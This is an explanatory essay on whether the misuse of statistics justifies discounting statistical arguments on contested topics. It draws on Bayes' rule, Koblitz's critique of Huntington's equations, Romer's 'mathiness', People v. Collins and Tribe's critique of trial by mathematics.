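# Whether the misuse of statistics is a reason to discount statistical arguments on contested topics

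## The dispute and the ideas needed to follow it

People who argue about crime, schools, medicine or taxes often support their case with statistics: counts, averages, rates and the inferences they draw from them. A person misuses statistics by drawing a conclusion that the numbers do not support, whether on purpose or by mistake. Everyone agrees that this happens, but people disagree about how a listener should respond, especially on emotionally charged questions. Some distrust statistical arguments on such questions because mathematics can make a weak argument look strong. Their opponents keep using statistics and reply that the same objection would rule out every quantitative argument. Others would weigh each statistic by the strength of the data behind it. The dispute belongs to epistemology, the branch of philosophy that deals with knowledge and the reasons for belief.

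One example of the dispute is an exchange in the online magazine Law & Liberty. In *Statisticians Against Humanity*, Richard Gunderman attacked statistics through three of its founders. Francis Galton worked on correlation and coined the word "eugenics" in 1883 for breeding better human beings. Karl Pearson developed the chi-square test, and Ronald Fisher introduced randomization into experiments. Gunderman argued that each man grew so used to treating people as categories and frequencies that he was led to eugenics and racism. He also argued, independently of the biographies, that after a researcher has recorded someone's weight, income and IQ, most of the person's character and life remains unmeasured.

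In reply, *Damned Lies versus Statistics*, published in Law & Liberty, accused Gunderman of mistaking a correlation for a cause. Much of the British intelligentsia at the time, including John Maynard Keynes and Virginia Woolf, held views similar to Galton's and Pearson's, so statistics need not have produced those views in the two men. The article agreed that critics should target misuse, such as bad data and misapplied inference, but rejected the idea that the founders' beliefs count against the discipline.

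The reply has the stronger argument about the biographies. Three men are too few to show that statistics leads people to eugenics. Showing that would require finding out whether statisticians took up eugenics more often than other educated people of their day, which is itself a statistical question. But the two writers disagree less than their tone suggests. Gunderman grants at the end that statistics "can enlighten us" if people apply them properly, and objects only to treating them as the best or only way to understand human life. The reply gives one example of what statistics have achieved, claiming that they showed the inhumanity of COVID-19 lockdowns. That example is unlikely to reassure a reader who already distrusts statistics on divisive questions.

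The dispute keeps recurring. *The ideologues* (2022), a post on the blog Why Evolution Is True, replied to an essay by Aubrey Clayton on eugenics and statistics. The post's sarcastic subtitle was "why we can't use statistics any more". In *Who Shall and Shall Not Have a Place in the World?*, Hu (2025) asked whether anyone can separate the eugenicist roots of statistics from "proper" science.

### The catch-22

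People who object to statistics have often objected to anecdotes as well. Suppose two colleagues are arguing about whether the death penalty deters murder. The first says it doesn't, citing a brother who was a prison chaplain for twenty years and never met a killer who had thought about the penalty beforehand. The second objects that this is an anecdote. The first then suggests comparing murder rates in neighboring states with and without the death penalty, but the second replies that you can get any answer you like by choosing the states and the years. The first asks what evidence the second would accept.

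Each objection is fair on its own. The chaplain met only people who had killed, so he could not have met anyone the penalty had deterred, and the choice of states and years can change the result of such a comparison. Together, though, the objections put the first speaker in a catch-22, a situation whose rules leave no way out, because the case is dismissed as anecdote if it lacks numbers and as manipulation if it includes them. Defenders of statistics add that this kind of distrust proves too much, meaning that its reasoning would also condemn arguments that everyone accepts.

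The second speaker can still escape the charge by answering the last question. He might say he would accept a comparison if the researchers had chosen the states and years before they saw any murder rates. Somebody might meet that demand, so there is no trap. If he can't think of anything he would accept, his complaint was never really about the choice of states and years.

### What follows from the fact of misuse

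People might draw any of three conclusions from the premise that statistics are misused, and they often shift from one to another while arguing. The skeptical colleague might reject the method and hold that he can learn nothing about deterrence from any comparison of murder rates. He might instead discount this particular claim, which means giving it less weight than its stated result would call for at face value. Or he might check the claim more closely by finding out which states the researchers compared and what happens to the result when they add others.

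These conclusions need different support. To reject the method, the colleague needs a premise about statistical arguments in general, or at least about all of them on this topic. To discount the claim, he needs some reason to think that figures like this one turn up fairly often even when the claim is false. To justify checking the figure, he needs only the possibility of an error and an answer that matters enough to be worth the trouble. Checking can also strengthen the figure. If he finds that the researchers used every state with adequate records, he should trust their comparison more. Once he has looked for a fault and found none, he can no longer discount the figure for that fault. Someone with no time to check may have to settle for discounting.

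*The Eugenics History of Statistics*, a chapter of a statistics textbook, covers the forced sterilizations in the United States, which continued into the 1970s. It still concludes that the methods of Galton and Fisher are mathematically sound, whatever the two men wanted from them. It calls for vigilance because similar misuses can occur today, which amounts to advice to check statistical arguments harder.

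The usual answer to people who would reject statistics because others misuse them is the Latin maxim *abusus non tollit usum* ("abuse does not cancel use"), which Merriam-Webster explains as meaning that misuse of a thing is no argument against its proper use. Aristotle made a similar argument in the *Rhetoric*, where he defended the study of persuasion against people who feared what an unjust speaker could do with it. He replied that one could bring the same charge against all good things except virtue, and above all against the most useful ones, such as strength, health, wealth and generalship. He also thought persuasion was worth learning because someone who can argue both sides of a question will see the facts more clearly and be able to refute an opponent who argues unfairly.

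The maxim "abuse does not cancel use" is an argument only against rejecting statistics altogether. Forged banknotes are no reason to reject money, but they are an excellent reason for a shopkeeper to check a large note. If a town were full of forgeries, he might reasonably value an unchecked note at less than its face value. He would not be committing the fallacy the maxim warns of, because he has no objection to genuine notes and is only unsure whether this is one. Similarly, the maxim does not answer someone who asks whether the murder figures in front of him are a use or an abuse of statistics.

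The case is harder if the forgeries are so good that the shopkeeper cannot tell them from real notes and stops taking large notes altogether. In practice he has rejected large notes, but his reason is how common forgeries are and how hard they are to detect, so the maxim does not apply. A person who ignored all statistics on some topic for the same reason would be discounting them to zero, and would need to show how common misuse is on that topic and how hard it is to spot.

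Rejecting statistical arguments also creates a practical problem, because a listener who does so will still hear figures but have fewer means of judging them. The statistician Andrew Gelman describes this difficulty in *A world without statistics* (2014). He thinks that medicine would have managed fairly well without statistics, since nobody needs them to see that penicillin works, and he complains that researchers often use them as a substitute for careful measurement. But he borrows a remark from the baseball writer Bill James that the alternative to good statistics is "bad statistics", not "no statistics". Commentators who know no statistics still quote numbers, and they pick them out without context.

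### What makes a topic contested

A topic is contested when informed people disagree about it and many people care which answer is accepted. Whether the death penalty deters murder is contested in this sense. Scholars can disagree for decades over the date of a manuscript, but the topic isn't contested if hardly anyone else cares about the answer. Whether smoking causes lung cancer is no longer contested, because informed people stopped disagreeing about it long ago, even though tobacco companies cared a great deal about the answer.

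According to an essay in The Guardian, excerpted in the Dayton Daily News, trust in statistics has become one of the issues that divide western democracies. Statistics were supposed to calm controversies by giving people who share little else some common ground, but in the essay's account they seem to make some controversies worse.

Misuse may also be more likely on contested topics, most obviously because people have a motive for it. Andone (2022), in *On Numerical Arguments in Policymaking*, points out that people in policy debates want to win, and sometimes need to win to survive politically, so they use numbers as "ammunition" for positions they already hold. In one of her examples, some local governments in China underreported air pollution between 2015 and 2017, which spared them harder targets for reducing it. But people can also misuse statistics without ill will. The sociologist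 Joel Best, in an essay reposted on NowComment, distinguishes statistics that are "born bad", because they come from guesses or dubious data, from sound ones that people later spoil by rewording them. Someone who likes a conclusion has less reason to notice either fault.

Another reason is that numbers make an official seem impartial to an audience, as Andone observes, even when nobody has defended their validity, and few citizens can test them. During the pandemic, some policymakers cited studies in which masks worked if 80% of people wore good ones, while others cited studies in which masks alone were never enough. Supporters of masks then said that their opponents could not be trusted because the studies on that side were less valid, and members of the public could do little except choose whom to believe.

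Even an honest count can mislead through the choice of what to measure or report. Every statistic depends on somebody's decision about what to count and which figure to emphasize, as Best stresses in his books. Boyd (2020), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Statistics*, criticizes a chart on the CNBC website that showed monthly job gains and losses in the United States and presented their V shape as a sign of a "V-shaped recovery". If an economy with 100 jobs loses 20 in one month and gains 2 in the next, the monthly changes of 0, −20 and +2 form a V, but the number of jobs goes from 100 to 80 to 82, and nine-tenths of the loss remains. The choice of figure matters for risks too. If a food raises the chance of a disease from 1 in 100,000 to 2 in 100,000, writers can correctly report either that the risk has doubled or that it has risen by a thousandth of a percentage point.

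This makes it plausible, but does not prove, that misuse is more common on contested topics. Andone collects examples and does not measure how often misuse occurs. Contested topics also attract opponents who are eager to find mistakes, which works against misuse. Boyd, for example, protested against the "V-shaped" chart the same month. A wrong figure on an uncontested topic may go unnoticed for years.

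### Bayes' rule in odds form

So far "weight" has been a loose word. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, makes it exact, and the rule is easiest to use with odds. The odds on a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 75% is the same as odds of 3 to 1. When new evidence arrives,

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of the evidence if the claim is false. The University of Dundee's *Bayes' rule* sets out the two steps that lead from the more familiar version of the rule to the odds form. In the familiar version, the probability of a claim given the evidence equals the probability of the evidence given the claim, times the old probability of the claim, divided by the overall probability of the evidence. The first step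 is to write this equation once for the claim and once for its denial. The second is to divide the claim's equation by the denial's, which cancels the overall probability of the evidence and leaves the odds form.

Suppose a study would give a certain result with probability 0.8 if a claim is true and with probability 0.1 if it is false. The likelihood ratio is 0.8 / 0.1 = 8, so a person who began at even odds, 1 to 1, should move to 8 to 1 after seeing that result. The probability is the first number in the odds divided by the sum of the two, which here is 8/9, or 89%. *Introduction to Bayes rule odds form* uses the same method to convert odds of 3 to 4 into 3/7, or 43%. Counting cases also gives 8/9. If 100 true claims and 100 false ones were each studied once, the result would appear 80 times for the true claims and 10 times for the false ones, so 80 of the 90 results would belong to true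 claims.

The starting point matters greatly. Someone who thought the claim had only a 1% chance, odds of 1 to 99, should move to 8 to 99, which is about 7%. Reading the 0.8 as the probability that the claim is true would be a bad mistake, a version of which lawyers call the prosecutor's fallacy. The word "likelihood" makes this mistake easy to make, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* calls the term unfortunate but by now unavoidable. A likelihood measures how strongly a hypothesis predicts the data, not how probable the hypothesis is.

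It is also easy to forget the lower half of the ratio. Evidence that fits a claim perfectly does not change the odds if it would fit the denial equally well, because the ratio is then 1. The chaplain's story has this problem. He would tell the same story even if the death penalty deterred everyone who stopped to think about it, because the only killers left for him to meet would be those who had not thought about it.

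The rule also shows that two people can disagree after seeing the same evidence without either being unreasonable. If the ratio is 8, both multiply their odds by 8. A doubter who starts at 1 to 16 ends at 1 to 2, or 33%, and a believer who starts at 4 to 1 ends at 32 to 1, or 97%, so they are still on opposite sides. According to the Dundee text, assigning probabilities remains subjective, but the rule removes the subjectivity from updating them.

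Forensic science has largely adopted this way of weighing evidence. According to a review, *What is the best way to present LRs* (2025), the vast majority of experts in forensic inference and statistics regard the likelihood ratio as the logically correct framework. They agree on the form of the reasoning, but the numbers used in it still have to be estimated. A laboratory can often estimate how frequently two unrelated samples would match by chance. Nobody has a comparable estimate of how often a comparison of murder rates would favor deterrence if there were no deterrent effect, which depends partly on how the analyst chose the states and years. A suspicion of misuse therefore bears first of all on the likelihood ratio. Discounting a statistical claim means multiplying the old odds by a ratio closer to 1 than the stated result would suggest.

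## The case for distrusting mathematical arguments on contested topics

People who distrust mathematical arguments on contested topics rarely object to arithmetic itself; they think the existence of a calculation is weak evidence. When many people care about a question, somebody will produce an impressive calculation for each side, whether or not that side is right. In terms of Bayes' rule, the calculation is almost as likely to appear if the claim is false as if it is true, so its existence should hardly move a listener. These skeptics say it moves listeners anyway because of mathematical dressing, which is mathematics that makes an argument look stronger without adding evidence or valid inference.

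The number theorist Neal Koblitz set out much of the case in his essay *Mathematics as Propaganda* (1981). The case consists of four claims: most readers cannot check the mathematics, precise figures suggest evidence that nobody has, the argument leaves out whatever is hard to measure, and a bad calculation takes less work to make than to refute.

### How a calculation can persuade without evidence

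Koblitz begins with a Tonight Show interview in which Paul Ehrlich, who wrote *The Population Bomb*, held up a piece of cardboard with the equation D = N × I. D was the total damage to the environment, N the number of people and I the effect of each person. Ehrlich said the equation proved that nobody could control pollution while the population grew unchecked. The host, Johnny Carson, scratched his head and said he had never understood much mathematics but that it all looked impressive.

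A viewer who wasn't intimidated could have answered Ehrlich without mathematical training. If I is the average damage per person, the equation is true by definition, because an average is the total divided by the number of people. It would still hold if the population tripled, damage per person fell by 90% and pollution therefore fell by 70%. So it gives no reason to prefer birth control to regulating factories. Koblitz asks whether I is the same for the president of Hooker Chemical as for you or me, and worries that an intimidated viewer would never ask. He thinks it takes much more knowledge and self-confidence to challenge an argument when it is presented as exact science.

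Precision can mislead a reader even when every step is correct. Koblitz used to give first-year students three models of world population, each starting from the figures at the time, 4 billion people and growth of 2% a year. If the rate stays at 2%, there will be 29.6 billion people after a century. If growth slows as the population nears a ceiling of 8 billion, there will be 7.9 billion. If the growth rate itself shrinks by 2% each year, there will be 9.5 billion. The starting figures fit all three models equally well, yet the largest answer is nearly four times the smallest. Someone who saw only "29.6 billion" would reasonably infer from the decimal that the forecaster knew the answer to within a tenth of a billion.

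Koblitz's example of what measurement leaves out comes from *Time on the Cross* (1974), in which the economic historians Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman used computer analysis of a mass of records to argue that American slavery was more humane and more efficient than historians had believed. They reported that the average slave on the Barrow plantation received 0.7 whippings a year. The historian Thomas Haskell, whom Koblitz quotes, replied that the figure was too low because they had miscounted both the slaves and the whippings, but he thought the choice of measure was the more serious fault. Owners whipped one person to frighten everyone who saw it or heard about it, and people on that plantation had to watch a whipping about eighty times a year. Haskell pointed out that the same kind of average would give 0.00002 lynchings per Black American in 1893, when mobs lynched 155 people.

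The book also illustrates the difference in effort between making a statistical argument and checking it. The Wall Street Journal, Time, Newsweek and about three dozen other major publications reviewed it, many enthusiastically, before specialists had checked the calculations. The criticism that followed filled three volumes.

Refuting the psychologist Cyril Burt took even longer. Burt reported that the IQs of identical twins raised apart had a correlation of 0.771 (where 1 is a perfect match) for 21 pairs in 1955, "more than 30" pairs in 1958 and 53 pairs in 1966. For twins raised together, he reported 0.944 all three times. Adding new pairs should have changed the third decimal place, and probably the second. The psychologist Leon Kamin seems to have been the first to notice. By then, Burt's work had helped shape the British system of selecting children for schools at eleven, and Arthur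 Jensen had used it to argue that special programs for disadvantaged children were futile. But the exact figures also helped expose Burt, because Kamin would have had much less to check if Burt had written only that separated twins were strikingly alike.

Koblitz admits that he has used statistics misleadingly himself. In 1969 he drew a graph for a leaflet supporting strikers at General Electric, showing the company's profits beside the number of Americans killed in Vietnam. He knew that any two rising quantities can look alike if the scales are chosen to suit, and that a hostile reader could accuse him of implying that the profits had caused the deaths. People who agreed with the strikers, he says, would probably have thought the graph an acceptable shortcut. His admission is good evidence for his position. He understood the trick and still used it for a cause he supported, so listeners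 cannot assume that people who understand such tricks will avoid them.

### Huntington's equations

The most famous target of Koblitz's essay was Samuel Huntington, a political scientist at Harvard. Huntington (1968), in *Political Order in Changing Societies*, argued that modernization makes countries unstable when people's wants grow faster than anyone can satisfy them. "Social mobilization" was his name for the changes that raise wants, such as schooling, literacy, migration to cities and exposure to mass media. He summed up the argument in three equations:

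social mobilization / economic development = social frustration

social frustration / mobility opportunities = political participation

political participation / political institutionalization = political instability

Koblitz asked what units the quantities in Huntington's three equations were measured in, and whether ordinary algebra applied to them. If it does, the equations together imply that social mobilization equals economic development times mobility opportunities times political institutionalization times political instability. Anyone who accepts the three equations must also accept this one, though it seems unlikely that anyone would propose it. An acquaintance of Koblitz made similar criticisms in a seminar and met resistance from both professors and students, some of whom had trouble following the algebra.

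Huntington answered that he had used the mathematical terms as a kind of shorthand for complicated relationships among things that nobody can fully quantify, according to the newsletter of the Consortium of Social Science Associations, COSSA (1987). Read as shorthand, the first equation means that frustration rises with social mobilization and falls with economic development, which is a sensible hypothesis. But mobilization and development were both rising in the countries Huntington was writing about, and you can't tell from the shorthand which would have the larger effect. You could tell from a real fraction: if mobilization triples while development doubles, frustration goes up by half. But that calculation requires scales on which "twice as mobilized" means something. Huntington settles the question in prose instead, by saying that wants grow much faster than a society's ability to satisfy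 them, so a reader could delete the equations without losing any part of the argument.

The same page of the book does contain modest evidence for Huntington's theory that doesn't depend on the equations. He cites an analysis of 62 countries, 26 with low "systemic frustration" and 36 with high. Only six of the 26 "satisfied societies" were highly unstable, and only two of the 36 dissatisfied ones were highly stable. The overall correlation between frustration and instability was 0.50, which means that variation in one is associated with about a quarter of the variation in the other.

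One of the 26 satisfied societies was South Africa under apartheid. Huntington had taken the classification from other researchers, and he listed South Africa among the six exceptions, as a satisfied but unstable country. If he had needed to defend in plain words the idea that South Africans were satisfied under apartheid, he would surely have noticed a problem with the index. But it is hard to see the mistake as a deliberate attempt to mislead, because it hurt his own case. A frustrated and unstable South Africa would have fitted the theory.

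Serge Lang, a Yale mathematician, took up the criticism when Huntington was a candidate for the National Academy of Sciences, which advises the American government. Members rejected Huntington in 1986, and Lang spent the following year mailing them documents against him. In April 1987 the nomination came before 530 members at the annual meeting, and opponents blocked it again after a long floor fight, as Barron reported in *NAS Rejects Huntington For Second Straight Year*. Huntington had done well in the mail ballot of the whole membership, but a third of those attending the meeting could reject any nominee, according to COSSA.

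Lang made his case in The Harvard Crimson's *On a Recent Non-Election to the NAS*. He wrote that he objected to the "illusion" of a scientific setting for Huntington's political opinions, not to Huntington having them. He noted that the word "modernization" appeared both on the page with the equations and in an article where Huntington had suggested that driving Vietnamese peasants into cities might be the answer to rural revolution. Huntington had based that article on a study for the State Department, and Lang complained that he could not get a copy, saying that scientists are supposed to let others see their data.

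Huntington's defenders suspected that the academy had rejected him for political reasons. He had supported American policy early in the Vietnam War and had taken research money from the CIA. Eleven of the academy's social scientists signed a letter that called his use of mathematics appropriate and raised the same possibility of political motives. Herbert Simon, a Nobel laureate in economics, defended formal reasoning about quantities that one can rank but not measure, and debated it with Koblitz in a mathematics magazine. *Unclad emperors* (Simon, 1988) replied to *A tale of three equations; or the emperors have no clothes* (Koblitz, 1988). Because members may have voted on political grounds, the academy's vote is poor evidence about the equations.

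Another member of the social science section, speaking anonymously, said of the critics, "I don't know that any social scientist would meet their standards." But Koblitz, in asking about units, required only that someone who writes a fraction be able to say what he is dividing by what. Plenty of social scientists can do that, including those whose correlations Huntington cites, because they counted something. The objection would be strong if the critics had wanted social scientists to prove things as mathematicians do, since nobody studying revolutions could.

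Some critics went further. Edward Anders, a chemist in the geophysics section, wanted any section that nominated weak candidates to be punished with a smaller quota of new members. Lang said he did not want to condemn whole disciplines, and admitted that he had "no quantitative measurement" of how many people in sociology or political science were purveyors of pseudo-science. Discounting political science in general would require at least a rough estimate of that number.

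### Mathiness

The economist Paul Romer later named this fault "mathiness". In *Mathiness in the Theory of Economic Growth* (2015), he described it as writing that mixes words and symbols, as mathematical theory does, but connects them so loosely that an author can slide from one meaning to another. A theorem may hold for a variable in a model while the text gives that variable an everyday name. Readers may then believe something about the everyday thing that nobody has shown, even if the algebra is flawless.

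Romer accepted mathematics itself and used it in the work on economic growth that made his name. His model of good practice was Robert Solow's 1956 growth theory, in which the word "capital" corresponds both to a symbol in the equations and to machines and buildings that people can see and statisticians can add up. Huntington's "social frustration" also appears in equations about whole societies, but it fails the test of corresponding to something people can observe and measure. This test is more useful than a general suspicion of symbols because it gives readers something definite to look for.

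He also thought that mathiness harms honest theorists. Readers who met a little of it would trust every mathematical paper slightly less but keep checking the arguments. If they met too much, they would stop checking. Authors would then have no reason to do the hard work of tying words to symbols, and eventually only mathiness would be left.

### People v. Collins

In June 1964 someone pushed Juanita Brooks to the ground in a Los Angeles alley and took her purse. She saw a young woman with blondish hair running away. A neighbor saw a white woman with a dark blonde ponytail run out of the alley and get into a yellow car driven by a bearded Black man. Police arrested Malcolm and Janet Collins, who resembled the description, but the identifications were weak because Brooks had never seen the man and the neighbor had been unsure of Malcolm at a lineup.

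The prosecutor therefore called a mathematics instructor to explain the product rule, by which you multiply the probabilities of independent events to get the probability that all of them occur. The prosecutor then supplied six probabilities of his own, listed in the encyclopedia entry *People v. Collins*: 1 in 10 for a yellow car, 1 in 4 for a man with a mustache, 1 in 10 for a woman with a ponytail, 1 in 3 for a blonde woman, 1 in 10 for a Black man with a beard and 1 in 1,000 for an interracial couple in a car. Their product is 1 in 12 million. He told the jurors that his figures were conservative and that the real chance was more like one in a billion, and they convicted both defendants.

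In *People v. Collins* (1968), the California Supreme Court reversed Malcolm's conviction. Janet had not appealed. The court found no evidence for any of the six numbers. The instructor had admitted that he could not say how common yellow cars were, and the prosecutor had gone ahead with a guess. The prosecutor had also invited the jurors to use their own estimates, but a juror who did so would have accepted the method, and one who thought the final figure was off by a factor of ten would still have got 1 in 1.2 million.

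The prosecutor also gave no reason to think the six features were independent. Most men with beards also have mustaches, so a mustache adds little once you know about the beard. If every bearded man had one, the calculation should leave out the factor of 1 in 4 for the mustache, and the result would be 1 in 3 million.

The third error would have remained even if the figure of 1 in 12 million had been right. The figure estimates how rare such couples are, but the prosecutor treated it as the probability that the Collinses were innocent. Suppose that 12 million couples could have been in the alley and that only the description points to the Collinses. The odds of their guilt start at about 1 to 12 million. If the guilty couple is certain to fit the description, the match multiplies those odds by 12 million, which makes them even. With 3 million possible couples, the odds would be 4 to 1, or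 an 80% probability of guilt. Neither figure is close to proof beyond a reasonable doubt, and both assume that the witnesses saw correctly. The court pointed out that the driver's beard might have been false.

In an appendix, the judges worked out how likely it was that a second couple fitted the description. Among 12 million couples, each with a 1 in 12 million chance of fitting, there is about a 37% chance that none fits, 37% that exactly one does and 26% that two or more do. The witnesses had seen one such couple, which rules out the first possibility, so the chance that there was another is 26 in 63, or slightly over 40%.

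The judges who wrote the appendix too relied on a number they had no evidence for. The court conceded that nobody could determine the number of possible couples, and said only that it exceeded several million. The appendix's formula gives a result above 40% only if there are more than 11 million couples. With 3 million, it gives 12%. Even 12%, though, is enough to defeat an argument that put the chance of a mistake at 1 in 12 million.

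The opinion called mathematics "a veritable sorcerer in our computerized society" and warned that it must not cast a spell over jurors. The judges doubted that many jurors could resist giving a numerical index of guilt too much weight, or that many defense lawyers could explain what was wrong with it. They were guessing about psychology, and experimenters have since tested whether equations sway people in this way. The court added that it intended "no general disapproval" of mathematics, and its later decisions were consistent with this. In *People v. Soto* (1999), the California Supreme Court recalled that it had accepted a cautious version of the product rule for DNA evidence, which uses the probabilities most favorable to the accused. By 2008 it said the rule had "gained general acceptance" among the relevant scientists, according to Prison Legal News' *Cold Case Hits Use Vastly Exaggerated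 DNA “Match” Statistics*, which criticized the court as too trusting. Geneticists can measure how common a DNA marker is, whereas no one had measured how common ponytails were in San Pedro.

### Tribe and his critics

In 1970, Michael Finkelstein, a lawyer, and William Fairley, a statistician, proposed that experts show jurors how to use Bayes' rule, a correct mathematical method that might avoid the errors in Collins. In their example, a palm print on a murder weapon matches the defendant's, and only one person in a thousand has a print like it. A juror whose other evidence suggested a 25% chance of guilt, or odds of 1 to 3, would multiply those odds by 1,000 to get 1,000 to 3, or a 99.7% chance of guilt.

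The legal scholar Laurence Tribe attacked the proposal in *Trial by Mathematics* (1971). He argued that the one-in-a-thousand figure would lead jurors to neglect doubts that had no figure attached. An innocent man's print could be on the knife because he had handled it earlier, or because someone had framed him. If there is even a 1% chance of this, the probability of finding a matching print when the defendant is innocent rises from 0.1% to about 1.1%, and the likelihood ratio falls from 1,000 to about 90. The juror should then be 97% sure of guilt, which leaves a chance of innocence about ten times what the expert's calculation gave. Nearly all of that chance comes from the possibility of earlier handling or framing, which nobody measured.

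Tribe also raised objections that better estimates would not answer. He argued that asking jurors for a starting probability of guilt is hard to reconcile with the presumption of innocence, and that a legal system that stated its standard of proof as a percentage would announce how many innocent people it was prepared to convict.

Finkelstein and Fairley replied that jurors have to combine the print with the rest of the evidence somehow, and that doing it by intuition does not remove the difficulties. They have a good point about framing. A juror who doesn't use Bayes' rule can also overlook the possibility that the defendant was framed, and applying the rule shows how much that possibility matters. Tribe has a stronger argument about what happens in a courtroom, where one side's expert announces 99.7% and the other side has only a story about how the print might have got there. His objections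 to putting a number on reasonable doubt do not depend on anyone making a mistake, so a better calculation could not answer them.

A similar argument arose over published probabilities that artificial intelligence will wipe out humanity. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that forecasters had no comparable past events or tested theory from which to derive such numbers, and that a good record on ordinary questions does not establish skill at predicting something so rare. Defenders of such estimates say that people who refuse to give a number still act on some view of the risk, and the blogger Scott Alexander argued along these lines in *In Continued Defense of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024). "Unlikely" could mean one chance in ten or one in ten thousand, while a number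 at least makes clear what the speaker believes. This is a good reason for forecasters to state their numbers, but it does not settle Narayanan and Kapoor's question of how far governments should rely on them.

### What a reader who cannot check should do

Alexander had earlier written as someone faced with mathematics he could not follow. His *Getting Eulered* takes its title from a story about the philosopher Denis Diderot, whose atheism was scandalizing the Russian court. Catherine the Great asked the mathematician Leonhard Euler to humiliate him. Euler announced that (a + bⁿ)/n = x, and that therefore God exists, and Diderot, who knew no algebra, could not answer. Alexander says the story is very likely false, but that he thinks about it a lot.

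He says he is better at history and philosophy than at mathematics, and that people with the opposite strengths sometimes tell him a page of equations refutes something he believes. If he dismisses the equations as sophistry, he will never learn of mistakes that only mathematics can reveal. If he gives in, anyone with a mathematics degree can push him around. Statistics worries him most, and he imagines a biologist in the 1950s trying to answer Ronald Fisher's attack on the evidence that smoking causes cancer.

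Alexander's solution is to "route around" the mathematics. Diderot should have ignored the algebra and asked why it would prove the existence of God even if it were correct. Alexander tried this on a long technical critique of IQ research by the philosopher Clark Glymour, one paragraph of which he said he could not understand on his best day. He decided that Glymour was trying to prove that adjusting for confounders (other factors that might explain a correlation) does not always remove them. Alexander already believed that, so he granted the point and looked for evidence that did not depend on any single adjustment. The more lead children are exposed to, the lower their IQs. When states took lead out of gasoline at different times, children's outcomes improved on a matching schedule. Babies exposed to lead before birth have smaller heads, which is hard to attribute to bad schools.

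The advice works well on several of the arguments above. Even if we accept Ehrlich's equation, it implies nothing about birth control, and Huntington's adds nothing to what he had already said in prose. The advice would also have worked in the Collins trial if a juror had asked what followed from the rarity of such couples, although the judges thought few jurors would see the flaw.

To use it, though, you have to know what the mathematics is supposed to prove, and that can be the hard part. One commenter, who had not read Glymour, told Alexander he had misunderstood Glymour, who the commenter thought was objecting to IQ as a measurement. Another replied that Alexander was right, and that Glymour himself went on to say the technical point in the baffling paragraph did not matter much. Alexander seems to have guessed correctly, but he could not confirm it himself.

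Asking what a statistic would prove if it were correct also doesn't help when the conclusion really would follow. Burt's correlations, if genuine, were relevant evidence that IQ is largely inherited, and asking what they would prove could not have exposed the suspicious decimals. In the nineteenth century the physicist Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was too young for Darwin's theory. A biologist who asked what Kelvin's calculation would prove if it were correct would have concluded that it would prove Darwin wrong. The economist Paul Samuelson, who brings up the case in his comments on the Huntington affair for COSSA, notes that physicists rejected Kelvin's conclusion once they knew about radioactivity.

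The biologist could have kept relying on the other evidence for evolution and concluded that Kelvin had probably made a mistake somewhere, without knowing where. Alexander relies on the same idea when he says that several different arguments usually support a true claim, and that one piece of mathematics is unlikely to refute them all. This is reasonable, but it assumes that the arguments are independent, the same assumption that undermined the prosecutor's case in Collins. Five independent pieces of evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, have a combined ratio of 243. If one hidden factor, such as poverty, could account for all five, the combined ratio might be little more than 3. Alexander's evidence about lead is persuasive because it would take a different hidden factor to explain away each part. Readers have to judge case by case whether evidence is independent in this way.

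He admits that his solution is not very satisfying, and that it would have failed if he had wanted to defend the statistical methods themselves. It also fails where statistics are the only good evidence available. Someone who wants to know whether the death penalty deters murder can't avoid comparing murder rates, because the other evidence is mostly stories like the chaplain's. One commenter suggested asking friends who are good at mathematics. Another, a doctoral student in mathematics, replied that mathematicians are nearly as lost as everyone else outside their own specialty. You would need to ask a statistician, and on a contested topic you can usually find statisticians on both sides.

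## The case that this distrust would condemn all quantitative reasoning

Defenders of statistics often ask skeptics to apply their objection to a conclusion they already accept. Suppose a skeptic dismisses a comparison of murder rates because numbers can mislead. Numbers can mislead people about smoking too, yet the skeptic probably believes that smoking causes lung cancer, and researchers could not have established that without counting cases. The objection therefore proves too much. Written out in full, the argument is:

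1. The critic dismisses a quantitative argument for some reason.
2. The same reason applies equally well to every quantitative argument.
3. Anyone who dismisses one argument for a reason should dismiss every argument to which that reason applies equally well.
4. So the critic should dismiss every quantitative argument.
5. But some quantitative arguments deserve belief, including the one about smoking.
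6. So the critic's reason is not good enough to justify dismissing an argument.

A critic whose only reason for distrust is that numbers can mislead has no good answer to this argument. Any number can mislead somebody, so premise 2 is true of that reason, and the rest follows. Words can mislead too, so a critic who applied the reason consistently would have to discount every argument.

Premise 2 is false if the critic says that a particular calculation is meaningless. Koblitz objected that Samuel Huntington had divided one quantity by another without giving their units. That objection doesn't apply to a death rate, which is a number of deaths divided by a number of people. Koblitz could therefore reject Huntington's equations without rejecting any of epidemiology.

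Many skeptics think that people produce misleading numbers so often on contested topics that a listener can't rely on any of them. If they mean that listeners should ignore such numbers, the objection that their distrust proves too much still has force. The link between smoking and cancer was contested in the 1950s, and a smoker who ignored all statistics on contested topics would have ignored the warnings. The objection is weak if they mean only that listeners should discount the numbers, because it isn't absurd to discount all statistics on contested topics to some extent. A smoker who cut the likelihood ratio of every study from 10 to 2 would still have reached a combined ratio of 1,024 after ten studies, provided that the studies' faults were independent.

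### Simon's defense of implicit mathematics

Herbert Simon, in his reply to Koblitz, gave a different defense that doesn't depend on the successes of statistics. He argued that people who reason about magnitudes in ordinary words are already using mathematics, whether or not they notice. Someone might say that crime falls when punishment becomes more certain, that punishment becomes more certain when there are more police, and that more police would therefore reduce crime. That person has combined two relationships between quantities to get a third, without measuring anything.

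A quantity is ordinal if we can rank its values but can't say how far apart they are. Simon thought that much of social science and much of common sense consists of reasoning about ordinal quantities. Reasoning from a sketched graph is also ordinal when the reader cares only whether a curve rises or falls. He wanted mathematicians to write materials for teaching this kind of reasoning, which he said would help social scientists far more than lectures about their pretensions. He had held a similar view since at least 1978, when he wrote in *The uses of mathematics in the social sciences* that methods relying only on order were particularly useful in the social sciences outside economics.

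If Simon is right, a skeptic can't avoid mathematical error by insisting on plain words. The inference about the police could be wrong, for example because extra police are slow to reach the places where crimes happen, and it would be wrong in the same way if someone wrote it in symbols.

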